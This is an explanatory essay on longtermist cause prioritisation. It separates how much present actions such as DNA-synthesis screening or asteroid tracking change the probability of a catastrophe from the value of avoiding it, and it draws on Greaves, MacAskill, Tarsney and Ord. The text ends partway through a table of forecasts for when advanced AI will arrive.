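# How present actions can affect a future catastrophe, and what avoiding it would be worth

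## Two questions to ask about a possible catastrophe

An engineered pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of a pathogen that people have designed or altered. One might come in five years, in twenty, or never, and it might kill thousands of people or, at the extreme, everyone. Philosophers and policy analysts who study such dangers ask two questions. The first is whether anything that governments, companies or scientists do now changes the probability that the catastrophe happens. The chain of events by which an action changes that probability is the action's causal pathway. The second question is how much better the world would be, over all time, if the catastrophe did not happen. That difference is the value of avoidance.

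Anyone who recommends spending money or effort on a risk needs a good answer to both questions, and the answers rest on different evidence. How much we can influence a pandemic depends on laboratories, laws and supply chains. The value of avoiding one depends on how long humanity would last without it, how well people would live, and ethics.

### Evidence about influence: the trade in DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from a genetic sequence needs the physical DNA or RNA, which commercial suppliers make to order. To screen an order, a supplier compares the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or refuses the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes these suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and a real pathogen. Requiring them to screen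 orders is a near-term decision, meaning a choice in the next few years that changes a later risk.

Governments are making such decisions now. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes how screening in the United States moved from voluntary industry practice to executive and legislative action, and covers parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that comes into full force in October 2027. Under it, anyone who takes federal money for life-science research must buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen every order of 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) or more. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can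 still buy from anyone, and that a later administration can revise the rule. Britain is still considering a law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. By ChinaTalk's count, China has about a third of the world's DNA-synthesis providers, so a buyer whom American suppliers refuse may find a seller elsewhere.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* estimates how much difference safeguards could make. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records, for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI lets half of all non-experts synthesise influenza, but fell to 0.4% if AI companies also hardened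 their models against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. On these estimates, the two safeguards together would remove about two-thirds of the risk. These are judgements about an imagined situation, and the 0.4% does not isolate the effect of screening. The experts were also wrong about a related question. Most of them expected no AI system to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Better data on suppliers, customers and AI models could still improve the estimate, and none of that data concerns the far future.

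The likelihood of a catastrophe is separate from both questions. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* describes a 2022 tournament in which forecasters rated biological risk as less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or human extinction. That ranking does not show which of the three risks is easiest to reduce, because people may have no control over a likely catastrophe and yet may be able to reduce the risk of an unlikely one easily.

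### Evidence about value

Someone could know everything about the DNA trade without knowing how bad it would be if everyone died. Because the long-run future is so uncertain, writers on the subject use expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) give the example of a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300, which has an expected value of £3. They count future people the same way. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, a billion years from now, with ten billion people living in each century. The expected number of future people is then at least 100 trillion, over 10,000 times the number alive today.

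That is a shaky estimate of fact. It becomes an estimate of value only with moral premises, such as that a life in a thousand years counts as much as one now, and that it is a loss if good lives never begin. Philosophers dispute the second premise in particular, and on some views extinction would not be so bad. But someone could settle all these disputes and still not know whether a screening rule would stop anybody.

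### Four combinations

Since the questions rest on different evidence, any answer to one can go with any answer to the other.

A pandemic that could kill everyone is one example. Experts expected safeguards to cut the risk of large epidemics by two-thirds, though the institute did not ask them about extinction. If safeguards cut the risk of the worst outbreaks by a roughly similar amount, influence is high. The value of avoidance is also high if humanity would otherwise have had a long and good future.

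If the safeguards were the same but the outbreak were smaller, killing 100,000 people, influence would be as high as before. The deaths would be terrible, but humanity would recover. The value of avoiding them is low only in comparison with the 100 trillion expected lives in the estimate above, of which 100,000 is a billionth.

Present actions have little influence on the risk of extinction from large asteroids because so little of that risk remains, though extinction by asteroid would be as great a loss to the future as extinction by virus. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, cite an estimate of 1 in 150 million for the chance that an asteroid more than 10 km across hits the Earth in the next hundred years. They assume that 1% of such impacts would end humanity and that advance warning would lower the risk by 5%. On these figures, finding every remaining asteroid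 of that size, at a cost of up to $1.2 billion, would reduce the probability of extinction by about 1 in 300 billion.

The heat death of the universe is low on both counts. Nobody can prevent it, and if humanity lasted until then, it would have no possible future left to lose.

Greaves and MacAskill's valuation of asteroid tracking shows the same independence. They estimate that NASA's Spaceguard Survey, which began tracking near-Earth asteroids in 1996, lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ for every $100 spent. They apply the same estimate to expected future populations of 10²⁴, 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, and get 500 million lives, 500 lives and 0.05 lives saved per $100. Insecticide-treated bednets, their benchmark for near-term good, save about 0.025 lives per $100.

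The two questions are independent only in the sense that answering one does not settle the other. A single fact can still affect both answers. If pathogens become easier to engineer every decade, safeguards have more risk to reduce, but a later outbreak is also more likely to cut short whatever future the safeguards secured.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

Human extinction is the death of all human beings, leaving no human descendants. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential for a good future. Greaves (2023) explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* why these two terms, which are easy to confuse, should be kept distinct.

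A catastrophe can be existential without causing extinction if it destroys most of what would have made humanity's future worth having. A nuclear war might leave a small population living at subsistence level that never rebuilds advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keep most future people in misery.

Extinction is also not sufficient for a catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so only a premature extinction counts. Even a premature extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if the beings that replaced humans, artificial or not, had the intelligence and capacity for well-being that make human lives matter. Greaves therefore narrows the "extinction" in the loose definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

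The wider term is harder to define, and proposed definitions differ on what is lost. One definition is based on the value that the future actually turns out to lose. On that definition, nobody living just after a totalitarian takeover could be sure that it was an existential catastrophe, since the regime might yet fall. The definition also has the odd implication that helping a stranger across the road could be an existential catastrophe. Doing so changes, through a long chain of accidents, which people are later born, and one of them might found a permanent dictatorship a century later.

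The most familiar definitions, by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, refer to lost potential instead. But if potential means the best future that is still possible, a global dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown would not reduce it, and such a dictatorship surely ought to count as a catastrophe. Greaves concludes that "potential" has to take account of probabilities, and that it then means the same thing as expected value.

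She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Write V for the value of the future, C for the event in question, and X for the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The size condition is then

E[V] − E[V if C] > α × (E[V] − E[V if X])

where E[V] is expected value as things stand and α is a large fraction; she suggests 90%, and allows that 50% would also be reasonable. In words, the event has to destroy most of what immediate extinction would destroy. "Permanent" excludes a vast but brief episode of suffering after which life returns to normal. The "if" is causal. Suppose a dictatorship has secretly made itself impossible to remove, and its subjects find out ten years later. Their discovery is dreadful news, but it makes nothing worse, so the catastrophe was the takeover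 and not the discovery.

Calling an event an extinction leaves open the question of how bad it would be, whereas calling it an existential catastrophe already claims that a great deal of value would be lost. Greaves acknowledges that her definition, which uses premature extinction as its yardstick, picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is itself very bad. People who doubt that, perhaps because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness or because of what humans do to other animals, would need a different yardstick. Using either term still leaves open the other question, whether anyone can change the odds.

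### How the two questions get mixed up

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in the most important choices people face today, and strong longtermism is the view that they matter most. Greaves and MacAskill argue that in the most important decisions, any option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They start the far future at around a hundred years from now. Their claim depends on both the value of the future and people's ability to influence it. Their paper argues for the size of the future and for that ability in separate sections, though the wider debate separates the two less clearly.

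One mistake is to treat the size of the future as evidence that an action works. *A case against strong longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows why this is tempting. With 10²⁴ expected future lives, an action that lowers existential risk by 2.5 × 10⁻²⁶ per $100 does as much good as the best global health charities. By that standard, it would be worth spending the GDP of the United States to lower the risk by 0.0000000000005%. The essay treats this as a reason to reject strong longtermism as a guide, since even the most speculative project seems to meet the standard. The arithmetic is right, but it only shows how small a reduction in risk would be enough, not that any particular project would achieve it. A project with no effect on the risk is worth nothing to the future, however many people might live in it, and one that accidentally raises the risk does more harm the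 larger the future is.

*Against longtermism* (2020) puts the worry more sharply, arguing that one could defeat the case for funding any charitable cause "by fiddling with the numbers". The worry is most serious where the figure for influence is a guess. For work on the safety of advanced AI, Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would avert 1% of such cases. Multiplied by 10²⁴ future lives, that comes to a trillion lives for every $100. The total stays enormous even if the guess is cut drastically, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the spending would help at all.

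The opposite mistake is to treat doubt about whether an action would work as doubt about whether the future matters. *Possible misconceptions about strong longtermism*, another Forum essay, addresses the objection that trying to influence the far future is pointless because nobody can forecast that far. It replies that the catastrophe could come soon, and that only its permanence extends into the far future. Even if the objection succeeded, it would show that our influence is low or unknown, not that extinction would be a small loss. Someone who thinks the loss would be small can reasonably leave the subject alone, but someone who thinks it would be immense, and knows of no action that would prevent it, has a reason to fund research that might find one or to save the money until one turns up. Greaves and MacAskill propose both for that situation.

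## Splitting the expected value of an action into its parts

Influence over a catastrophe and the value of avoiding it combine by multiplication. Take a single catastrophe, and an action that changes its probability and nothing else. Let q be the probability of the catastrophe if nobody acts, and q′ its probability if somebody does. Let A be the expected value of the future if the world avoids the catastrophe, and H its expected value if the catastrophe happens. Weighting each outcome by its probability, the future is worth

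q × H + (1 − q) × A without the action, and

q′ × H + (1 − q′) × A with it.

The gain from acting is the difference between the two, which simplifies to

gain = (q − q′) × (A − H)

In words, the gain is the reduction in the probability of the catastrophe times the value of avoidance.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a DNA-screening programme lowers the chance that an engineered pandemic kills everyone this century from 2% to 1.5%. If humanity avoids the pandemic, it can expect another 20 centuries with 10 billion people living in each, or 200 billion lives. If the pandemic happens, there are no more lives. Suppose also that all of the future lives are good and that each counts as one unit of value. The programme has a 1 in 200 chance of securing all 200 billion lives, so its expected value is 0.005 × 200 billion, or 1 billion lives. This is why Greaves can write that even a tiny reduction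 in the probability of an existential catastrophe could plausibly have very high expected value.

### How errors carry through

An error in either factor changes the total in the same proportion. If the programme lowers the risk by only a tenth as much as its designers think, its value falls to 100 million lives. Its value is also 100 million if the designers are right about the risk but humanity would last only two more centuries. If both estimates are ten times too high, the true figure is 10 million. Errors can also cancel. Someone who overestimates the programme's effect tenfold and underestimates the size of the future tenfold still gets the right total, so people who agree on the total may disagree about both factors.

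Getting the sign wrong is worse. The philosopher Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the figure for influence is a difference between two probabilities, so it can be negative. If the programme's database of dangerous sequences leaked and raised the risk from 2% to 2.1%, the programme would cause an expected loss of 200 million lives. The value of avoidance can also be negative if future lives would contain more suffering than happiness, in which case even a programme that worked perfectly would do harm.

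Another easy mistake is to use a relative reduction where the formula needs an absolute one. Cutting a 2% risk by a quarter removes 0.5 percentage points, but the same relative cut to a 0.02% risk removes only 0.005 percentage points, which would reduce the gain in the example from 1 billion lives to 10 million. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected safeguards to cut epidemic risk by two-thirds, which is an absolute reduction of only 0.85 percentage points a year.

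Real estimates of influence differ by far more than a factor of ten. Tarsney makes a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how much $1 million could raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years. He assumes that if everyone on Earth worked on nothing else throughout that time, the chance of survival would rise by at least one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of all the hours humanity will work in a thousand years. If every hour contributes equally, the money raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He considers this much too low, because the first hours spent on a neglected problem should achieve more than the average hour, and early work can prevent catastrophes that later work cannot.

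For comparison, he converts two published estimates to the same scale. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 2017 estimate for biosecurity spending implies between 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per $1 million. Todd's estimate from the same year for reducing extinction risk in general implies 10⁻⁷. The highest of these figures is 5 million times the lowest, so the estimated gain from spending the money varies by the same factor, even among people who agree on what the future is worth. Tarsney warns against taking any of the numbers too seriously.

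### Tarsney's four factors

Tarsney splits the value of avoidance, A − H, into parts, not all of which are determined by ethics. He considers any attempt to make a lasting difference, whether by preventing extinction, improving a constitution or changing moral attitudes. In each case, someone tries to bring about a state of the world that is better than its absence and would not otherwise have existed. They hope that the better state will last, but the attempt only matters in the long run if the worse state would have lasted too. The expected value of the attempt depends on four factors.

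| Factor | What has to be true | In the pandemic example | Question it belongs to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | At any given time, the better state is much better than the worse one | 10 billion people living good lives is much better than nobody | Value of avoidance |
| Tractability | Someone can substantially raise the probability that the world is in the better state at some future time | Screening lowers the risk by half a percentage point | Influence |
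| Persistence | The better state, once it exists, is unlikely to end soon | Humanity lasts another 20 centuries | Value of avoidance |
| Complement persistence | The worse state, once it exists, is unlikely to end soon | Nothing comparable to humanity replaces it in that time | Value of avoidance |

An attempt can do well on every factor except importance and still be worthless. Tarsney's example is burying a corrosion-resistant object deep underground. Anyone can do it, the object will probably still be there in a million years, and it would not have been there otherwise.

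Three of the four factors belong to the value of avoidance, and two of those three are questions of fact. Whether a civilisation that survives this century will last two more centuries or twenty depends on weapons, politics and volcanoes. In the example, changing only that forecast cuts the value of avoidance from 200 billion lives to 20 billion. Two people who disagree about "the value of the future" may therefore share the same moral views and differ only in their expectations about war. Importance depends partly on facts, namely how many people are alive at a time and how they live, and partly on moral premises.

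Complement persistence is easy to forget because extinction is nearly permanent. Suppose instead that the pandemic kills most people and civilisation collapses, but the survivors rebuild within three centuries and the world is then as it would have been. Avoiding the collapse makes a difference for three centuries, not twenty, and is worth at most about 30 billion lives. The recovery is a nullifying event, a later event after which it no longer matters whether the world avoided the earlier catastrophe. A second pandemic that wipes out the humanity that survived the first is also a nullifying event. Avoiding a catastrophe makes a difference only until the first nullifying event of either kind, so the less persistent of the two states limits how long the difference lasts.

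In general, the value of avoidance is a sum over all future times. Each term is how much better the better state would be at that time, multiplied by the probability that no nullifying event has happened by then. That probability shrinks over time, and Tarsney compares its effect to that of a discount rate. In one of his models, over part of the range he considers, a tenfold error in the yearly rate of nullifying events changes the answer about ten-thousandfold.

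Tarsney suspects that persistence is where the case for working on the far future is most likely to fail, for two reasons. First, standard estimates of the value of preventing extinction exceed any near-term good by so many powers of ten that ordinary pessimism about importance or tractability is unlikely to close the gap, but a discount that compounds over millions of years could. Second, doubts about persistence count only against projects that need their effects to last, while general doubts about whether altruists can change the world, or whether the changes they want would make people better off, apply equally to near-term charity.

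Here, the causal pathway ends at the catastrophe, so persistence counts towards the value of avoidance. If the catastrophe is a pandemic, for example, how long humanity survives afterwards is part of what avoiding it is worth. One could instead count persistence as part of influence, as people do when they say that nobody can affect the world thousands of years from now. The pathway would then extend to, say, the year 4000, and every threat to humanity in between would be an obstacle to influence.

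Other frameworks also treat duration as a separate factor. In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) divide the value of any feature of the world into its significance (its average value per unit of time) and its persistence. They then consider its contingency, or how far it depended on the decision in question. In *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, Ord writes the total value of the future as its average value at a time multiplied by how long it lasts.

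Ord's formula shows that the value of different improvements depends on duration in different ways. The value of preventing an existential catastrophe is proportional to humanity's whole potential, so it rises with both average value and duration. A permanent improvement of a fixed size, such as a constant yearly addition to the world's happiness, is worth the yearly amount times the duration, however good or bad the rest of life is. Bringing all progress forward by a year changes every later year, but its value does not grow with the number of years, because it mostly moves value from one time to another.

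### Existential impact and trajectory impact

The simple product takes A to be the same number whether or not anyone acts. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, drop that assumption. They compare any action x with a baseline action b, which is to waste the time or money in question. Their formula uses two quantities for each action:

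- P is the probability that no existential catastrophe happens. It is Pₓ if someone takes action x, and P_b if they take the baseline action.
- K is the expected value of the future given that no existential catastrophe happens. It is Kₓ after action x, and K_b after the baseline action.

They measure value relative to a world in which catastrophe is certain, so a future with a catastrophe counts as zero. The expected value of x is then Pₓ × Kₓ, and that of the baseline is P_b × K_b. Adding and subtracting Pₓ × K_b splits the difference between them into two parts:

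gain = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

(Pₓ − P_b) × K_b is the action's existential impact, the gain from making an existential catastrophe less likely. This is the simple product in different notation. Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b) is the action's trajectory impact, the gain from making the future better or worse given that no existential catastrophe happens. A lasting change of this kind is called a trajectory change. If Kₓ equals K_b, the trajectory impact is zero and the simple product gives the action's full expected value.

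MacAskill and Assadi illustrate the difference with a case called Strong World Government. Small terrorist groups could kill everyone on Earth with advanced bioweapons, and the world's governments must decide whether to unite under a strong central authority. If they do, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0. But the new government would reduce cultural and moral diversity and entrench authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every later time.

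If a surviving future without the world government is worth 100, then P_b is 0.99, Pₓ is 1, K_b is 100 and Kₓ is 95. Existential impact is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1. Trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. Forming the government therefore loses 4 overall, or 4% of the value of a surviving future without it. Comparing the two options directly gives the same result, since the future's expected value is 95 with the government and 99 without it.

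Anyone using the simple product alone would have calculated a gain of 1 and chosen the government. Bostrom's Maxipok principle, that anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, would have led to the same choice. Forethought's *Against Maxipok* calls this "saving the world in a way that makes it worse". A reply to the Forum version objects that Bostrom offered the principle only as a rule of thumb, which can be useful despite a counterexample.

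The figures of 1% and 5% are invented, so the case is not evidence about real world governments. It shows only that the two impacts can have opposite signs and that the trajectory impact can be the larger. By the same arithmetic, removing a 1% risk is worth giving up as much as 1% of the value of everything that follows, and removing a 10% risk is worth giving up as much as 10%.

The result also depends heavily on the words "at every later time". Suppose humanity would last 20 centuries, each equally valuable, and that people overthrew the government after two centuries and recovered completely. The loss would be 5% of a tenth of the future, or 0.5% of the whole, and the government would be the better choice by 0.5%. With these numbers, the government is the worse choice only if its harmful effects last more than four centuries. MacAskill and Assadi think such lasting effects are a real possibility,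 but whether they are right is a question about persistence, which the case simply stipulates.

How one divides the total between the two impacts changes the size of each but not their sum. If one instead multiplied the change in probability by Kₓ and the change in value by P_b, the existential gain in the example would be 0.95 and the trajectory loss 4.95, again a net loss of 4. The split also depends on what counts as an existential catastrophe. A reply to *Against Maxipok* on the Forum suggests including permanent changes that leave the future less than 10% as good. By that standard, a world government that destroyed 95% of later value would be an existential catastrophe, and the harm would count as a lower Pₓ instead of a lower Kₓ.

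Setting the value of every catastrophe at zero also ignores how much catastrophes can differ. Some existential catastrophes, such as a permanent regime that keeps most people in misery, might be far worse than extinction. The formula would assign no value to making such a regime less cruel without making it less likely. Including that benefit would require another term for the change in value given that a catastrophe happens.

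### When the simple product fails

The simple product is wrong whenever an action also changes how good survival would be. Tarsney gives the example of research on aligning AI systems with human values, which might both raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years and make people's lives better if it does. His models include only one effect of each action. He argues that one effect will usually outweigh the others by orders of magnitude, so ignoring the rest loses little accuracy.

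That may often be true, but it does not show that the effect on survival dominates. An action that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million has an existential impact of about a millionth of the value of the future. A side effect that made the whole future worse by a little more than one part in a million would cancel it, and a side effect that small would be very hard to detect. Trajectory impact would be negligible if almost all likely futures were either excellent or close to worthless, a claim that MacAskill and Assadi reject.

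The product also fails when the way people avoid a catastrophe affects later risks. Tarsney assumes in his models that nullifying events are independent of the choice between the options, but this can easily be false for a given choice. A country might prevent a pandemic with a permanent screening system that also catches the next attempt to cause one, or with a secret research programme that teaches hundreds more people how to build dangerous viruses.

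In the screening example, suppose the programme raises later risks enough to shorten humanity's expected future of 20 centuries by 1%, or 20 years. The future is then worth 0.985 × 198 billion lives with the programme and 0.98 × 200 billion without it, so the programme's gain of 1 billion lives becomes a loss of nearly 1 billion. If the programme instead lengthened the future by 20 years, the gain would almost triple.

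The definition of the catastrophe determines where these effects appear in MacAskill and Assadi's formula. Their P covers existential catastrophes in general, so an effect on a catastrophe in 2500 is part of existential impact. This keeps the formula correct but makes Pₓ much harder to estimate, because data on DNA suppliers provide little evidence about risks in 2500. If P covers only this century's pandemic, the evidence on influence applies well to it, and the later risks go into K.

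The futures an action saves may also not be typical. K_b is an average over the futures in which humanity survives without help. The futures in which it survives only because of the programme may be ones where people are careless with dangerous technology, and they may not last long. If those futures contained 20 billion lives on average instead of 200 billion, the programme would be worth 100 million lives. The formula would still give it an existential impact of 1 billion, but adding these shorter futures would lower the average value of the futures in which humanity survives, so the trajectory impact would be minus 900 million.

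Humanity has to survive this year to reach any later one, so lowering the risk of extinction now raises the chance of reaching every later year, unless the action makes later years more dangerous or the worlds it saves were doomed anyway. In the extreme case, preventing extinction this year would only postpone it to the next.

Ord shows that the value of speeding up progress can depend on what finally ends humanity. Suppose all of humanity's progress came one year earlier. If an outside event ends humanity, such as the sun burning out, it still happens on the same date. Humanity then skips a year at today's level of value and gets an extra year at the level it has reached by the end, which is an improvement if life has become better in the meantime. But if humanity ends by inventing a technology that destroys it, that invention also comes a year earlier. Humanity then skips a year at today's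 level without gaining one later, so the future is worse as long as life today is worth having. Ord adds that this conclusion could change if faster progress also meant skipping a year's worth of risk.

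## How actions now can change a catastrophe five or twenty years away

Most people who work on a catastrophic risk cannot prevent the catastrophe themselves, so they try to change a decision that a government, company or laboratory will make in the next few years. That decision can increase or reduce a later hazard, which could lead to the catastrophe.

### From a report to a pandemic that never starts

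Suppose a biologist spends a year studying whether DNA suppliers notice when a customer splits an order for a dangerous virus into short, harmless-looking pieces. She finds that many do not. Officials drafting a screening rule read her report and add a requirement to check for split orders. Eight years later, a man who wants to start a pandemic cannot get the DNA he needs and gives up.

Any step in this story can fail. The officials may never read the report. The man may find a supplier in a country without the rule, or he may be too incompetent to build a virus, in which case the rule prevents nothing. An estimate of what the biologist's year achieves is the chance that her report changes the rule multiplied by how much that change lowers the probability of a pandemic.

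People can easily overestimate the chance that the report changes anything, because the officials might have thought of split orders themselves. If they would have added the same requirement two years later anyway, the report prevents only the attacks that the rule would stop in those two years.

Such decisions often have to be made years before the danger arrives, partly because rules take time to pass and come into force. The White House policy on synthetic DNA takes about a year to come into full force, and Britain has yet to pass a law. A government that waited for signs of an attack before drafting rules might still be holding consultations when the attack came.

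Some choices are also hard to take back. Once a scientist has published a method for making a virus more contagious, it is too late to keep the method from spreading. The first version of a standard also tends to last, because suppliers write software and train staff to meet it, and other governments may copy it. Changing it later can cost more than getting it right at the start. A person may therefore have more influence over a rule during the few months when the draft is open for comment than in the following ten years.

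Early gains can disappear, though. A later government can repeal the rule or stop enforcing it. New technology can also make the rule less effective. If more laboratories start printing DNA on their own machines, a rule for commercial suppliers will apply to fewer orders.

An early gain can even turn into a loss. Ord's March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines* gives the example of American export controls on the chips that China needs for advanced AI. If AI transforms the world in the next few years, the controls will have held China back when it mattered. But if the transformation takes until 2035, Ord thinks the controls may well have backfired, by giving China a strong reason to build its own chip industry and 13 years to get good at it.

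### An invented example with two dates

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose small groups will become able to make a pandemic virus, with a 30% chance that this happens in about five years and a 70% chance that it happens in about twenty. A campaigner has a 1% chance of changing a government's decision about DNA screening. The changed decision would lower the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points if the danger comes early, but by only 0.5 points if it comes late, because by then the screening rule may have lapsed or attackers may have found a way round it.

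If the campaigner succeeds, the expected reduction in risk is

0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.95 percentage points

She has only a 1% chance of succeeding, so the expected reduction from her work is

0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 percentage points

That is a little less than 1 in 10,000. The early danger accounts for 63% of the total, though it is less than half as likely as the late one.

If humanity can expect another 20 centuries, a catastrophe in five years destroys less than 1% more of the future than a catastrophe in twenty years, so nearness alone adds little to a danger's importance. The earlier catastrophe counts for more in the example because the decision can do four times as much about it. Different assumptions about the rule give quite different totals, even with the same dates and the same 1% chance of success.

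| What happens to the screening rule | Reduction if the danger comes in 5 years | Reduction if it comes in 20 years | Expected reduction from the campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| It takes effect soon and weakens over time | 2 points | 0.5 points | 0.0095 points |
| It takes seven years to come into force | 0 | 0.5 points | 0.0035 points |
| A later government repeals it after ten years | 2 points | 0 | 0.006 points |
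| It takes effect soon and works equally well for decades | 2 points | 2 points | 0.02 points |

If the rule lasts and keeps working, the campaigner has no need to know the date at all. She gets 0.02 points either way.

She could also wait ten years and try then. Waiting gives up any influence over the early danger, so it makes sense only if a later attempt would be much more likely to succeed or would lower the late risk by much more. If a decision taken in ten years would still lower the late risk by only 0.5 points, her chance of success would have to be more than 2.7%, nearly three times today's. But a rule written ten years from now could suit the technology of the time and might cut the late risk by 2 points, which would make waiting better even if her chance of success fell to 0.7%. Whether to act now therefore depends a good deal on how much people will learn in the meantime.

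### What to start early and what to leave until later

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) gives general reasons both for working early and for waiting. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is, and what would help. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She may then discover that AI was not the biggest risk, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway, or that regulation would have helped more. Nobody could blame her for failing to foresee this, but starting so early left her more exposed to bad luck than necessary.

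Some work is nevertheless worth more if it is done early. Ord includes research into priorities, because a group heading in the wrong direction should find out as soon as possible. Training is also better early, since a person who learns a skill at 25 has longer to use it than one who learns it at 50. Similarly, the sooner an organisation becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse, the longer it benefits.

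Early effort can also multiply. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour two or three decades later. Effort spent recruiting people who will recruit others can multiply faster still, and Ord thinks an extra hour of it early on could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He adds that growing too quickly can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

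He is least sure about what he calls serial depth. Builders cannot start the tenth storey of a skyscraper before they have finished the ninth, and some research may likewise consist of many stages that must be done in order. Adding more researchers at the end would not make up for the lost time. But his examples from business suggest that this justifies a head start of perhaps a couple of years, much less than twenty.

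Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that early work on growth or direction produces ten times as much. These are guesses, and his argument depends more on the direction of the effects than on their size.

A group working to prevent a catastrophe can grow much more in twenty years than in five. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, estimates that the effective altruism community, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, has historically grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a group would become 1.6 to 3 times as large in five years and 7 to 87 times as large in twenty. An 87-fold increase is hard to believe, since movements run out of people who are easy to recruit, and Forethought acknowledges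 that they can also die out or drift from their original values. But even a sevenfold increase makes recruitment look much better against a distant danger than a close one.

The same goes for projects that simply take a long time. A student introduced to biosecurity at 17 is unlikely to be running a government office at 22, but might be at 37. Forethought makes this point about AI, and adds that supporting a candidate for a junior political office is useful mainly if that person has time to rise. If the danger is near, it makes more sense to draw up detailed plans using existing techniques. If it turns out to be distant, the researchers who wrote those plans can move on to other problems, but someone who neglects recruitment for fifteen years cannot make up the lost growth at the end.

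Some specific research is worth doing early, even against a distant danger, because it helps later work. Ord mentions that it can reveal whether the risk is real, give the subject enough academic standing to attract other researchers, and provide something concrete to show donors.

Money is the easiest resource to save until people know more. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that a country could set up a fund that pays out whenever a good enough opportunity to help the far future appears. A later government might misuse the money, but a constitutional rule could make that less likely, and investment returns would compensate for some of the remaining risk. The fund would do little to help if the catastrophe came before anyone had spent the money.

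### A pathway that people understand fairly well

Asteroid detection is a useful comparison because each step is clear. Astronomers search for large objects near the Earth and calculate their paths. If they found one on a collision course, governments could try to deflect it, or build bunkers and store food so that some people would survive the cold and darkness after the impact. The search helps only if governments act on what it finds, but it lets them act early, when a small push would be enough to deflect the asteroid.

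Greaves and MacAskill report that NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million by 2012. By then it had tracked over 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 1 km across, and all of those at least 10 km across in 99% of the sky. Searching makes up most of the expected cost, because nobody has to pay for deflection unless the search finds an asteroid on course to hit Earth.

By their figures, the original $71 million survey lowered the risk of extinction by about 1 in 3 billion. Finding the remaining asteroids of 10 km or more would cost up to 17 times as much and lower the risk by about a hundredth as much. A dollar spent on the remaining search would therefore achieve less than a thousandth of what a dollar achieved in the original survey.

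Even on this pathway, the last step is partly guesswork. Nobody has deflected a 10 km asteroid, and the assumption that deflection and preparation would together lower the risk of extinction by 5% is only an estimate, though it looks cautious. If the true figure were zero, the survey would have prevented no extinctions, however well the telescopes worked.

A less well understood pathway can also be a better one to spend money on. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates of the risk of extinction from a pandemic over the next century that range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. They use a figure near the lower end, 1 in 22,000, and assume that $250 billion spent on health systems would cut the risk by 1%. Each $100 would then do several hundred times as much to prevent extinction as $100 spent on the remaining asteroids. The risk figure is so uncertain that this comparison could easily be wrong by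 a factor of a hundred, but even then the money would do more to prevent extinction if spent on pandemics.

### When advanced AI might arrive

People disagree about whether the danger from AI is real and when it would arrive. Ord collects forecasts of the date in *Broad Timelines*, but they are hard to compare because each forecaster has a different threshold in mind.

| Forecaster | What has to happen | Forecast |
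|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic | AI is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything | Most likely 2026 or 2027 (said in January 2025) |
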